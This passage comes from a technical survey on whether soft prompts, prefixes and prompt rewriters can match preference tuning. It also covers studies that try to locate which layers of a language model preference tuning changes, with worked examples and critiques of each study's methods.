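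This proves much less about language models than the word "universal" suggests, because Wang and colleagues designed the frozen weights to perform the lookup. The theorem does not imply that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The prompt may also need to be very long. For an input of two vectors of two numbers each, still with ten possible values per number, the list already has 10,000 entries.

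Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, also asked whether prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. A universality result of this kind shows that at least some frozen transformers can be reprogrammed through their input, but whether a particular model can be has to be tested empirically.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

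However, Wang and colleagues found a pair of training examples that a given one-layer transformer cannot fit with a soft prompt of any length. The two sequences, $[x_1,x_0]$ and $[x_2,x_0]$, end in the same vector $x_0$ but require different outputs at that position.

With a prompt in front, attention at the last position returns a weighted average of two things:

$$\lambda_i\,c_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p$$

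Here $c_i$ is what attention would gather from example $i$'s own tokens, and $p$ is what it would gather from the prompt. Both examples have the same prompt and the same $x_0$, which determines the attention query, so $p$ is the same in both. The weight $\lambda_i$ can differ between them.

In a simplified case, the required attention output is $(1,0,0)$ for one example and $(-1,0,0)$ for the other, while the examples' own contributions are $c_1=(0,1,0)$ and $c_2=(0,0,1)$. Both contributions are zero in the first coordinate, so that coordinate of the output must come entirely from $p$. The first coordinate of $p$ would therefore have to be positive for one example and negative for the other. Making the prompt longer doesn't help, because attention still combines all its vectors into one $p$. This is the same conflict as between prompts A and B, but it holds for changes of any size.

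The proof assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the MLP can produce the required outputs, and that the two sequences yield different vectors after attention. The vectors also need enough dimensions for the construction. Four are enough if the MLP is invertible.

Changing the MLP's weights removes the problem, because the two sequences give different vectors after attention and a retrained MLP can send each to its own target. Wang and colleagues checked this with ten-dimensional vectors and three pairs of examples built according to the proof. Beyond a certain length, extending the soft prompt no longer reduced the error. Training the MLP, either directly or through a rank-2 LoRA, brought the error almost to zero.

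This impossibility result is specific to prompts. An added input layer could give $x_0$ a different vector after $x_1$ than after $x_2$, so its attention query would no longer be the same in both examples. A new embedding table would give $x_0$ the same vector in both examples but could change the vectors for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and with them $c_1$ and $c_2$. Additional frozen layers might also let a prompt overcome the limitation, because the vector at the last position already differs between the examples after one layer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to several layers.

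The result for deep models depends on a strong condition. If, in every component, the outputs for two different inputs always differ by less than the inputs do, the residual connections keep the two inputs from ever ending up as exactly the same final vectors. A prompt then can't fit data in which different inputs share one output. This need not stop a prompt from making a model give much the same refusal to many harmful requests, because a refusal only requires similar token probabilities, which quite different final vectors can give. A trained language model also may not meet the condition, and soft prompts with large enough vectors can break it. In LLaMA 7B, the trained prompt vectors grew until the training loss levelled off, which fits the idea that large vectors break the condition but could have other causes.

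Wang and colleagues also compared how many trainable numbers each method needs to memorise $n$ examples in a one-layer model. With vectors of dimension $d$, some datasets require at least $n$ prompt vectors, or $nd$ numbers, while LoRA needs at most a constant multiple of $nd$. Both bounds are of order $nd$, so they don't by themselves show that prompts are less efficient.

### Whether a prefix can redirect attention

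A different limit is that prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can't change the relative attention a model pays to different parts of the user's text, according to *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). The paper argues that these methods can only bias an attention layer's output, so they can bring out skills that a pretrained model has but may be unable to teach it tasks that require new attention patterns.

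The claim follows from the softmax in attention. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two earlier words. If a prefix takes half of the total attention, the weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, because the prefix enlarges the sum that both weights are divided by and does nothing else to them. If the prefix receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the output becomes

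$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,p$$

where $o$ is the old output and $p$ is the prefix's contribution. The old output shrinks, and the prefix adds something to it.

This argument assumes that the text's own vectors are unchanged when they enter the layer. With a soft prompt, that is true only of the first layer. That layer's outputs change, so the second layer computes its attention from different vectors, and the 3-to-2 ratio may no longer hold. The added input layer isn't restricted this way even at the first original layer, because it changes the text's vectors before that layer receives them.

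Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that fixed attention explains why prefixes do badly on modern models. They trained prefixes on chat models and examined final-layer attention on one example from each of two datasets. They left out attention to the prefix and rescaled the rest to get the relative attention over the text. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this relative attention had changed considerably.

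Both groups therefore describe the same quantity under different conditions. Petrov and colleagues' argument applies to one layer with its incoming text vectors held fixed. The final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat receives vectors that 31 earlier layers have altered, each with its own trained prefix. A change in relative attention there is compatible with the single-layer mathematics, but it undercuts the idea that a prefix leaves relative attention fixed throughout a deep model. The evidence is still slight, since heatmaps for two examples don't establish how large or common such changes are, or that a prefix can produce whatever new pattern a task requires.

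*PrefixMemory-Tuning* also reports a measurement that doesn't help settle the dispute. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the hidden states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical states. The score was 0.998 after LoRA, 0.880 with a prefix of 16 vectors and 0.796 with 64. They treat changes in hidden states as a close approximation to changes in attention. But a prefix that only added a bias to each attention output would also change the hidden states, so Petrov and colleagues' account predicts a low score.

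They attribute the weak performance to competition for attention between the prefix and the text. If every position received equal attention, a prefix of 32 vectors would get half in front of a 32-token text and about 3% in front of a 1,000-token text. A long prefix can overwhelm the request, and a short one can lose its influence as the response grows. Training can make the prefix attract more than an equal share, but the competition remains. An added input layer avoids this competition because it directly changes the vector of every new token.

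A trained prefix can perform much worse than LoRA. After training on one example per answer category in a date-understanding task, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 21.3% with a prefix and 67.4% with LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues then moved the trained component out of the softmax, so that it no longer competes with the text for attention. With DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, this version raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 4.66 points, compared with 3.52 for LoRA. These results don't show how well an input-only change would do, because the new component acts inside the attention layers and they publish no preference result for an ordinary prefix.

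All of these prefixes had trained vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) tested trained vectors at the input alone and found that performance dropped significantly. Results from prefixes may therefore not carry over to soft prompts, which have trained vectors only at the input.

### Prompts as evidence about the source of a text

Theories of attention concern what the network can compute. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from what pretraining teaches it. Training data comes from many sources, and the best way to predict the next token is to work out which source the current text comes from. A well-trained network should therefore behave like a Bayesian predictor:

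$$P(\text{next token}\mid\text{text})=\sum_{\tau}P(\text{next token}\mid\tau,\text{text})\;P(\tau\mid\text{text})$$

Each $\tau$ is a possible source, and the last factor is the probability of that source given the text so far. On this view, a prompt is evidence that makes some sources more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't create new ones.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best possible predictor for these sequences follows Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips.

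Suppose someone now wants the network to predict a coin that always has a 0.2 probability of heads. After a prompt of eight flips with one head, the network predicts $2/10$. But if the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to $3/11$, or about 0.27, when it should have stayed at 0.2. A prompt of 998 flips with 199 heads also gives 0.2, and one more head barely changes it. A long enough prompt of ordinary flips can therefore bring the network as close as we like to always predicting 0.2.

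Soft prompts can be much shorter. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible prompts of six coin flips, and none was good enough. A soft prompt of six trained vectors made the network's predictions optimal for the 50 flips it was tuned on, and only slightly worse than optimal up to 200 flips. This worked in both a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The trained vectors don't correspond to any sequence of flips, so they can push the network into internal states that no real data would produce.

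The method fails when the target is a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other with 0.8. Each sequence comes from one coin, chosen at random. The best predictor's probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8. It is 0.68 after one head and about 0.80 after six heads in a row.

No prompt of flips can make the pretrained network do this. Without a prompt, it predicts heads with probability about 0.67 after one head, which is nearly right, and 0.875 after six, which is further off. After a prompt of three heads and three tails, it adjusts too slowly and predicts only 0.56 after one head. Prompting fails because the network starts with all coins equally likely, and any sequence of flips then yields a distribution over coins with a single peak. Balanced flips put that peak at a fair coin, which is neither of the two in the mixture.

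This reasoning covers only prompts made of real flips, so its conclusion might not hold for soft prompts. In the experiment, soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't reach the optimum, even when lengthened from six vectors to 25. Full weight tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum in the transformer.

Genewein and colleagues also trained the embedding matrix alone, the output matrix alone, and both together, and they classify all three as weight tuning. They report that two of these variants reached the optimum in the LSTM, but they name none that did so in the transformer. Strictly speaking, only the first variant changes the token embeddings alone, and because the vocabulary had just two tokens, there were only two vectors to adjust.

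If this account carries over to language models, it explains why a few examples can make a base model answer like an assistant. Pretraining text contains many polite, well-organised answers to questions, and URIAL's examples are strong evidence that the current text is one of them. The account also suggests that prompting would fall short when the desired mix of responses doesn't match any source in the pretraining data. Preference tuning can produce such a mix, because its optimum reweights the reference model's responses by their reward. A model that should keep two styles possible until the user's message determines which to use may be closer to the two-coin case.

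How far this carries over to large language models is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues describe a second limit, on target tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, but add that for a large model it is hard to say which behaviours those are. They also describe exceptions to the limit on mixtures. If pretraining used only two kinds of coin, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. A prompt could also make an ideal predictor that covers every computable source approximate any computable target, although the prompt might have to be very long. Large language models can follow quite complicated instructions in their prompts, so they may be less limited than a network trained only on coin flips.

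### Networks with random weights

Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts can work even in an untrained network, which the Bayesian account does not cover because such a network has learned no sources. They trained only a soft prompt for a transformer with random weights. The transformer's predictions came near the best possible for coins of any bias and did fairly well on the two-coin mixture, but they deteriorated rapidly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect in the untrained LSTM.

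Random layers evidently perform varied enough computation that training a few vectors can make use of it. So when an input change makes frozen layers produce some behaviour, they need not have already learned that behaviour.

However, coin flips are a very easy case. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights did barely better than always guessing the most common class. On the pretrained GPT-2, the same method matched or beat ordinary probes. Success on these tasks depended heavily on what the frozen layers had learned, and conversation presumably depends on it more.

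Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers*, went further by training the embedding and unembedding layers of transformers whose other weights were random. The trained models could solve some algorithmic tasks. This supports the idea that frozen middle layers can be useful, but it doesn't show that changing the input is enough, because the unembedding layer is the LM head, at the output end. According to Genewein and colleagues' summary of the results, training both ends was important on these tasks.

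### A bound on the gap between prompting and RLHF

None of these theories mentions reward. *Align-Pro* does, and it compares a trained prompt rewriter directly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rewriter, or prompter, turns a prompt $x$ into a new prompt $x'$ with probability $\rho(x'\mid x)$. The frozen model $\pi_F$ then answers $x'$, so a response $y$ has the probability

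$$\tilde\pi_\rho(y\mid x)=\sum_{x'}\pi_F(y\mid x')\,\rho(x'\mid x)$$

This is $f(T(x))$ with a random $T$ that can output only text. Training the prompter maximises the expected reward of the frozen model's responses, minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the initial prompter $\rho_{\text{sft}}$. The best prompter $\rho^*$ has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning, except that it reweights prompts instead of responses:

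$$\rho^*(x'\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho_{\text{sft}}(x'\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}R(x,x')\Big)$$

Here $R(x,x')$ is the average reward, judged against the original prompt, of the frozen model's responses to $x'$. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $\pi^*$ the RLHF optimum and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, with the smallest set to zero. *Align-Pro* proves that

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^*})\;\le\;& r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x),\pi_F(\cdot\mid x))\big]\\&+r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;x'\sim\rho_{\text{sft}}}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot\mid x),\pi_F(\cdot\mid x'))\big]\\&-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho_{\text{sft}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]\end{aligned}$$

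The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 to 1.

The top line compares the frozen model with the RLHF optimum on the original prompt, and no prompter can change it. In the earlier example with two responses, tuning raised the better response's probability from 0.40 to 0.83, so the distance is 0.43. With rewards of 0 and 1, this line contributes 0.43, which is exactly the difference in expected reward between the frozen model and the optimum.

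The middle line covers the damage the prompter might do before any training. If the prompter's rewordings hardly affect the frozen model's responses, this line is close to zero. It is exactly zero if the initial prompter always copies the prompt, but such a prompter could never learn to do anything else, because $\rho^*$ assigns zero probability to any rewording that $\rho_{\text{sft}}$ would never produce.

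The term on the bottom line is subtracted, so it lowers the bound. It grows with the distance between the trained prompter and the initial one. *Align-Pro* infers that a large enough distance can bring the bound down to zero, which would mean that prompting earns as much reward as RLHF.

That inference is optimistic because the divergence depends on what the frozen model does. Since $\rho^*$ is the best prompter under the penalty, $\lambda$ times its divergence can't exceed the reward gained by training it. If no rewording improves the frozen model's responses, there is no reward gain, so the divergence is zero and the gap remains.

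The bound can also greatly underestimate how much training the prompter helps. Suppose the initial prompter is equally likely to choose either of two rewordings, one with an average reward of 1 and the other with 0. At $\lambda=0.1$, the trained prompter nearly always chooses the better one, which raises the average reward by 0.5, but the bound accounts for an increase of only 0.07. A large bound therefore doesn't mean that prompting does badly, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap. *Align-Pro* leaves lower bounds to future work.

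The accompanying experiments tested two small prompters with two frozen models on prompts from three datasets. In each setting, GPT-4 compared 100 responses with those the frozen model gave without a prompter. The table gives the prompter's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Prompter | Frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
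| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

The prompter won more often than it lost in every setting but one. A separate reward model also scored its responses above those of the frozen model alone, and closer to those of the same model after RLHF. The experiments show that the method can help, but they don't test the theorem because they didn't estimate the terms of the bound.

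The baseline may also be flawed. In one published example, the response that supposedly came from an unaltered prompt opens by offering a refined version of the text for another language model, as a model might if it had received the prompter's own instruction to rephrase the text. If this happened often, the prompter's wins would be partly due to the baseline model receiving the wrong prompt. Both frozen models had also been through instruction tuning, so even a comparison with the right prompts would share BPO's weakness as evidence about where alignment comes from.

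## Which layers change in ordinary preference tuning

Preference tuning normally updates all of a model's weights, so what can be achieved by changing only the input embeddings doesn't tell us where ordinary tuning acts. Some comparisons of models before and after tuning point to the middle of the network, and others point to its last few layers. The studies looked at different models, but their different measurements probably explain much of the disagreement.

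### Swapping hidden states between two models

Chaudhury used activation patching to compare Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with 16 layers, with its Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. After running both models on the same prompt and response, Chaudhury ran the base model again with the tuned model's hidden states in place of its own after one layer. The quantity of interest is the margin

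$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)$$

which is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the base model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −60 and −58, a margin of −2. If patching at some layer changes them to −55 and −59, the margin becomes 4, and the effect of the patch is 6.

Chaudhury repeated this at every layer for 80 pairs from Anthropic's human-preference data. Patching raised the margin most at layer 8, counting from 0 to 15, and had little effect in the early and late layers. States from the tuned model's run on the preferred response raised the margin, while states from its run on the rejected response lowered it. Chaudhury concluded that alignment passes through a narrow bottleneck in the middle of the network.

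If the early layers contribute almost nothing, the added input layer seems to succeed in a way that ordinary training doesn't use. But the experiment has several weaknesses.

It isn't clear which kind of training the comparison captures. Chaudhury's text describes the Instruct model as the product of SFT, but in the results it is labeled a DPO model. Either way, the base model had been through neither stage, so the comparison includes all the changes made in turning it into a finished assistant.

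A regression meant to confirm the peak at layer 8 found the opposite of the expected relationship. It used LASSO, a method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect on each pair from the distances between the two models' hidden states at all 16 layers. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, but it was −0.18, so pairs on which the two models differed more at layer 8 showed smaller gains. The zero coefficients are also weak evidence that the other layers don't matter. The residual connection carries most of each state to the next layer, so distances at neighbouring layers should be strongly correlated, and LASSO tends to keep one of a correlated group and drop the rest.

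Chaudhury also rebuilt the tuned states from only their four largest directions of variation and found that patching these in worked about as well as patching the full states. According to the text, the four directions hold about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives 98.6% and describes layer 9, not layer 8. If the 15% figure is correct, a small part of the state would produce nearly all of the patch's effect, whereas if 98.6% is correct, the patch would contain almost the entire state and its success would be expected.

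The same table lists mean effects of about 160. If these are in the units of the margin, patching multiplied the odds of the preferred response by roughly $10^{69}$ on a typical pair, whereas the best window in *Hierarchical Alignment* raised them by about 50%. Response length might explain some of the larger effect, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 1, the total falls by 50 for a 50-token preferred response and by 100 for a 100-token rejected response. The margin then rises by 50, even though the model has only become worse at predicting text.

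### What a patched state carries with it

If the experimenter replaces the base model's states at one layer with the tuned model's at every position, the patched model is the tuned model up to that layer and the base model after it. The effect Chaudhury reports at layer 8 is therefore the combined effect of the tuned embeddings and all the tuned layers up to layer 8.

In a hypothetical four-layer model, tuning adds 1 to the margin at the first layer, 2 at the second and nothing afterwards. If these effects add up, patching after each layer in turn gives effects of 1, 3, 3 and 3. Patching after the last layer has as large an effect as patching after the second, although tuning didn't change the last layer. To locate the change, the experimenter has to look for the layers where the effect increases.

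By the same reasoning, the weak effects Chaudhury found in the late layers are odd. Only the base model's final normalisation and LM head come after the last layer, so patching every position at that layer's output should nearly reproduce the tuned model's margin. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which used patching to study answers to logic problems, omits the final layer for a similar reason.

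One explanation is that the two complete models have similar margins on these pairs. The peak at layer 8 would then be larger than the effect of the tuning itself. The peak could arise because patching gives the base model's upper layers states unlike any they normally process. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for examining reward models, also notes this limitation. Or Chaudhury may have patched only some positions, in which case the curve depends on which ones.

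The choice of positions can matter a great deal. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, the experimenters trained soft prefixes that changed a model's answers, then copied states from a run without the prefix into a run with it. They measured the share of the change that each patch removed:

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{prefixed}}-M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{prefixed}}-M_{\text{unprefixed}}}$$

$M$ is the score of the answer the prefix favours minus the score of the original answer. If the prefix raises $M$ from 1 to 5 and the patch lowers it to 1.8, the patch removes 3.2 of the 4-point increase, so $R$ is 0.8. In a 40-layer Qwen3.6 model, patching all the prompt's tokens at layer 35 gave an $R$ of 0.80 over 36 cases. Patching only the answer token gave 0.05, and patching only the tokens of the logic problem gave 0.00.

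The two runs differed only in the prefix before the prompt, yet a patch near the top of the model removed most of the prefix's effect. A strong patching effect at a late layer therefore does not rule out a cause at the input.

### Where preferences are readable

Sinha and colleagues measured the information about preferences in each layer's hidden states. They tuned three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, with six algorithms on versions of UltraFeedback. They trained rank-16 LoRA additions to the attention matrices in every layer and left the MLP weights unchanged.

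Two of the algorithms, PPO and GRPO, are reinforcement learning methods. The others are DPO and three variants of it. SimPO uses no reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT objective, and KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

For each pair of responses, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of the rejected response from the state at the end of the preferred one. They then trained a logistic regression probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish this difference vector from its negative. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. (Their appendix places the states at the end of the prompt, but the two responses would have identical states there, so this is probably a mistake.) The table lists the layer with the most accurate probe, that probe's accuracy, and each model's average score on MT-Bench.

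| Model | Tuning | Best layer | Probe accuracy (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 11 | 84.4 | 6.33 |
| | DPO | 13 | 80.3 | 6.45 |
| | KTO | 24 | 95.8 | 6.31 |
| | ORPO | 25 | 78.6 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 24 | 89.0 | 7.35 |
| | DPO | 20 | 84.7 | 7.39 |
| | KTO | 25 | 97.0 | 7.28 |
| | ORPO | 22 | 85.4 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 19 | 76.6 | 4.84 |
| | DPO | 18 | 76.7 | 4.70 |
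| | KTO | 22 | 92.2 | 4.70 |
| | ORPO | 18 | 76.9 | 4.70 |

Preferences were already readable before this tuning, and the layer where they were most readable usually shifted by only a few layers. That peak therefore mostly shows where a model represents the qualities that distinguish good responses from bad ones, not which layers tuning changed.

Probe accuracy also has little connection here with how well the models behave. KTO raised it by 8 to 16 points without improving MT-Bench scores. DPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen, while their MT-Bench scores hardly changed. ORPO ruined the Llama model's answers, but a probe could still pick out the preferred response nearly as often as after DPO. A probe can do well by detecting a feature that correlates with preference, such as length if people tend to prefer longer responses.

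The differences between algorithms may partly reflect the set-up. Sinha and colleagues seem to have probed each algorithm using its own version of UltraFeedback. KTO's version contains separately labelled responses instead of pairs, which may have made the probe's task easier. Sinha and colleagues also ran DPO and SimPO at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. When Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA at that rate on Qwen2.5-7B, the model barely changed. SimPO's probe results are almost identical to those before tuning. Sinha and colleagues conclude that SimPO largely preserves a model's internal geometry, but the model may just have had too little training for its geometry to change.

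The study then used two tools that break hidden states into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder represents each state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns paired features for two models at once, so it can show whether tuning strengthened, weakened or rotated a feature. Most features remained shared between the original and tuned models. ORPO weakened many of the shared features. DPO rotated many of them, which could explain why a linear probe became less accurate.

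These analyses can't confirm the depth of the change, because Sinha and colleagues trained the crosscoders only at the layer they had chosen using the probes and its two neighbours. Over 94% of the crosscoder features were never active by the end of training. For the KTO and ORPO versions of Llama, the crosscoders explained only 71% and 69% of the variance in the original model's states, below the researchers' own standard of 75%.

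### A nearly rank-one shift

Researchers can also study tuning by measuring how far it moves the hidden states and in how many directions. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal et al., 2025) argues, mainly from singular values, that DPO moves nearly all hidden states in the same direction.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and tuning shifts them by (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) on three prompts. Putting each shift in its own column gives

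$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&4&6\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column is a multiple of (2, 1), so the matrix has rank one and a single direction describes all of it. Singular values measure the matrix's size along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. Here they are about 8.37 and 0. If the third shift is (6, 4) instead, the columns no longer line up exactly, and the singular values become about 8.76 and 0.51. The matrix now has rank two, but it is nearly rank one, because the second value is only 6% of the first and a single direction still gives a good approximation.

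Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO and built a matrix of this kind from the changes in its final-layer hidden states. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. They also compared each prompt's shift with the average shift using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most values were between 0.92 and 0.96. Across the model's 32 layers, the shifts narrowed to one dominant direction in layers 22–30. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO nudges behaviour through the last few layers and leaves most of the model's internal structure unchanged.

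The shared direction is probably real, but with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96, between 8% and 15% of a shift's squared length lies outside the average direction. The second singular value is below a tenth of the first, so every other direction has less than 1% of the first one's squared size, and the remainder must be spread over roughly ten or more directions. This remainder is small, but it could contain whatever tuning does differently for different prompts.

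A shared direction may also reflect what all good answers have in common. The measured states probably come from the end of the prompt. If so, they determine only the first token of the response, and a general tendency to open politely would move them all the same way. The experiment also set the penalty strength $\beta$ to 1, ten times the value in *Hierarchical Alignment* and a hundred times Zhu and colleagues' usual value. A weaker penalty might allow more varied changes.

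The mathematical argument in *D-STEER* starts from the output. For two possible next tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$, the difference in log-probability is

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot(e_w-e_l)$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the LM head's vectors for the two tokens. DPO therefore pushes $h$ towards $e_w-e_l$. This is correct for a choice between two single tokens, but the vector $e_w-e_l$ is different for different tokens. Whole responses also differ in their hidden states once their texts diverge. The formula alone doesn't imply that every prompt's state moves in the same direction.

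A nearly rank-one shift in the top hidden states doesn't show that the upper layers' weights changed, because weights anywhere below could have caused it. When Zhu and colleagues trained only an added input layer, DPO pushed on the final hidden state in the same way, even though every weight in the upper layers stayed fixed. Raina and colleagues also kept the token embeddings fixed during training, so their experiment couldn't have found a change there.

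### Peaks near the top of the network

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, compared the geometry of hidden states in four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, intended as the same model before and after preference tuning. They call their main measure torsion. It comes from a matrix $M_\ell$ that records how each dimension of the hidden states at layer $\ell$ varies with each dimension at the next layer, across the tokens of a text. They take the part of this matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns trade places:

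$$S_\ell=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_\ell-M_\ell^{\top})$$

The torsion at layer $\ell$ is the size of $S_\ell$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and a torsion of $\sqrt2$, about 1.4. If both off-diagonal entries of $M$ were 3, torsion would be zero. The idea is to separate rotation between layers from stretching. For each prompt, Saha and colleagues found the layer where torsion increased most from the earlier model to the preference-tuned one.

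The average peak was at layer 29.6 in OLMo-2-7B, 30.1 in Tülu-3-8B, 20.3 in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.2 in Mistral-7B, all of which have 32 layers. In the first two models, the peak varied by only about one layer between prompts, but in Llama the standard deviation was 13.4 layers. Peaks spread evenly over all 32 layers would have a standard deviation of about 9.2, so many of Llama's peaks must be near the two ends of the network, and there may be few near the average of 20.3.

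The Llama and Mistral results have a more basic problem, because the appendix to *MENTIS* lists the same published checkpoint as both the "before" and the "after" model in each pair. If Saha and colleagues did compare each checkpoint with itself, there was no tuning to measure. The listing may be a documentation error, since they report a torsion difference of less than 0.0001 when a model is compared with itself, while Mistral's average changes were between 0.004 and 0.008. But until someone identifies the actual models, neither pair is good evidence about which layers tuning changes.

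The appendix lists separate SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo, so this is one of the few comparisons that isolate preference tuning, and its late peak is more informative than the others. Tülu's peak is very close to OLMo's, and Saha and colleagues suggest that a model's architecture determines the depth at which the peak occurs. However, Tülu-3-8B is built on Llama-3.1-8B and has the same architecture, yet the reported peaks for Tülu and Llama are very different. The Allen Institute for AI made both Tülu and OLMo and gave them closely related post-training, which could explain their similar peaks at least as well as architecture does.

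All the shifts are small. Torsion changed by 0.002 to 0.008 from a baseline of about 0.97 to 0.99, which is less than 1%. Safe prompts showed larger changes than unsafe ones in all four pairs, so the measure isn't just detecting refusals. But Saha and colleagues didn't test whether the layers with the largest shifts affect the models' answers, and they acknowledge that their measurements are only correlational.

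*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also finds the largest effects of DPO late in the network, usually in layers 21–30. Each layer is scored on how far its hidden states are compressed into a few directions and on how much the predicted next-token probabilities change between that layer and the next. In DPO-tuned models, compression rises sharply in the final layers, while the predictions change more and more smoothly.

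The prediction score may be biased towards late layers. Getting token probabilities from an intermediate layer means applying the LM head to a state that would normally pass through several more layers. These probabilities often differ substantially from the model's final prediction, especially in early layers. If later layers turn an early change into a preference, the change could have almost no effect on the score until close to the output.

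The evidence for a change concentrated near the output comes mostly from one research group and its own measures. Amitava Das, Aman Chadha and Vinija Jain are authors of *D-STEER*, *MENTIS* and *SPINAL*, and other authors appear on two of the three, so these papers shouldn't count as three independent findings. *GRAFT* adds little separate support because it has the same torsion measures, depth profile and set of 20,439 prompts as *MENTIS*, and also uses four model pairs.

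### Tracing a change to weights and positions

Tuning can change the hidden states at a layer without changing that layer's weights. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separated changes in weights from changes in hidden states by combining patching with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If the combined model behaves like the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers, the weights responsible for that behavior are probably in those layers.

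The study covered six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Linear probes could distinguish the two well, but the models' answers often failed to, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two models with published checkpoints from each training stage, the answers got worse during SFT, and stitching traced the decline to weights in the early layers.

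Patching located the same change elsewhere. From the middle of the network upward, the change transferred from one checkpoint to another through the hidden states at the question and the answer cue, which followed the text, but not through those at the text's own positions. Weights in the early layers had apparently altered how later positions used the text. Measuring only the upper hidden states would have revealed the change but not its source.

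In another task, the models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether the negated statements were true, but several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected this, mainly through weights in the middle layers. Since post-training changed the two behaviours through weights at different depths, "alignment" as a whole is unlikely to have a single location.

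Laubrock's results concern judgments about a text, not helpful style, and the authorship change came from SFT, not preference tuning. But they give a reason to be careful with Chaudhury's comparison of a base model with an Instruct model. Even if the peak at layer 8 is real, the weights responsible for it could be in lower layers, and SFT could have changed them.

### Three questions about depth

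Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers makes the results easier to compare, although the studies don't all number layers in the same way.

| Study | Models | What the study located | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Llama-3.2-1B | Largest patching effect | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Most accurate probe, six algorithms | 11–25 of 28 | 39–89% |
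| | Qwen3-4B | Same | 20–25 of 36 | 56–69% |
| | SmolLM3-3B | Same | 18–22 of 36 | 50–61% |
| Saha and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | Largest rise in torsion | 29.6 of 32 | 93% |
| | Tülu-3-8B | Same | 30.1 of 32 | 94% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Same, very wide variation | 20.3 of 32 | 63% |
| | Mistral-7B | Same | 14.2 of 32 | 44% |
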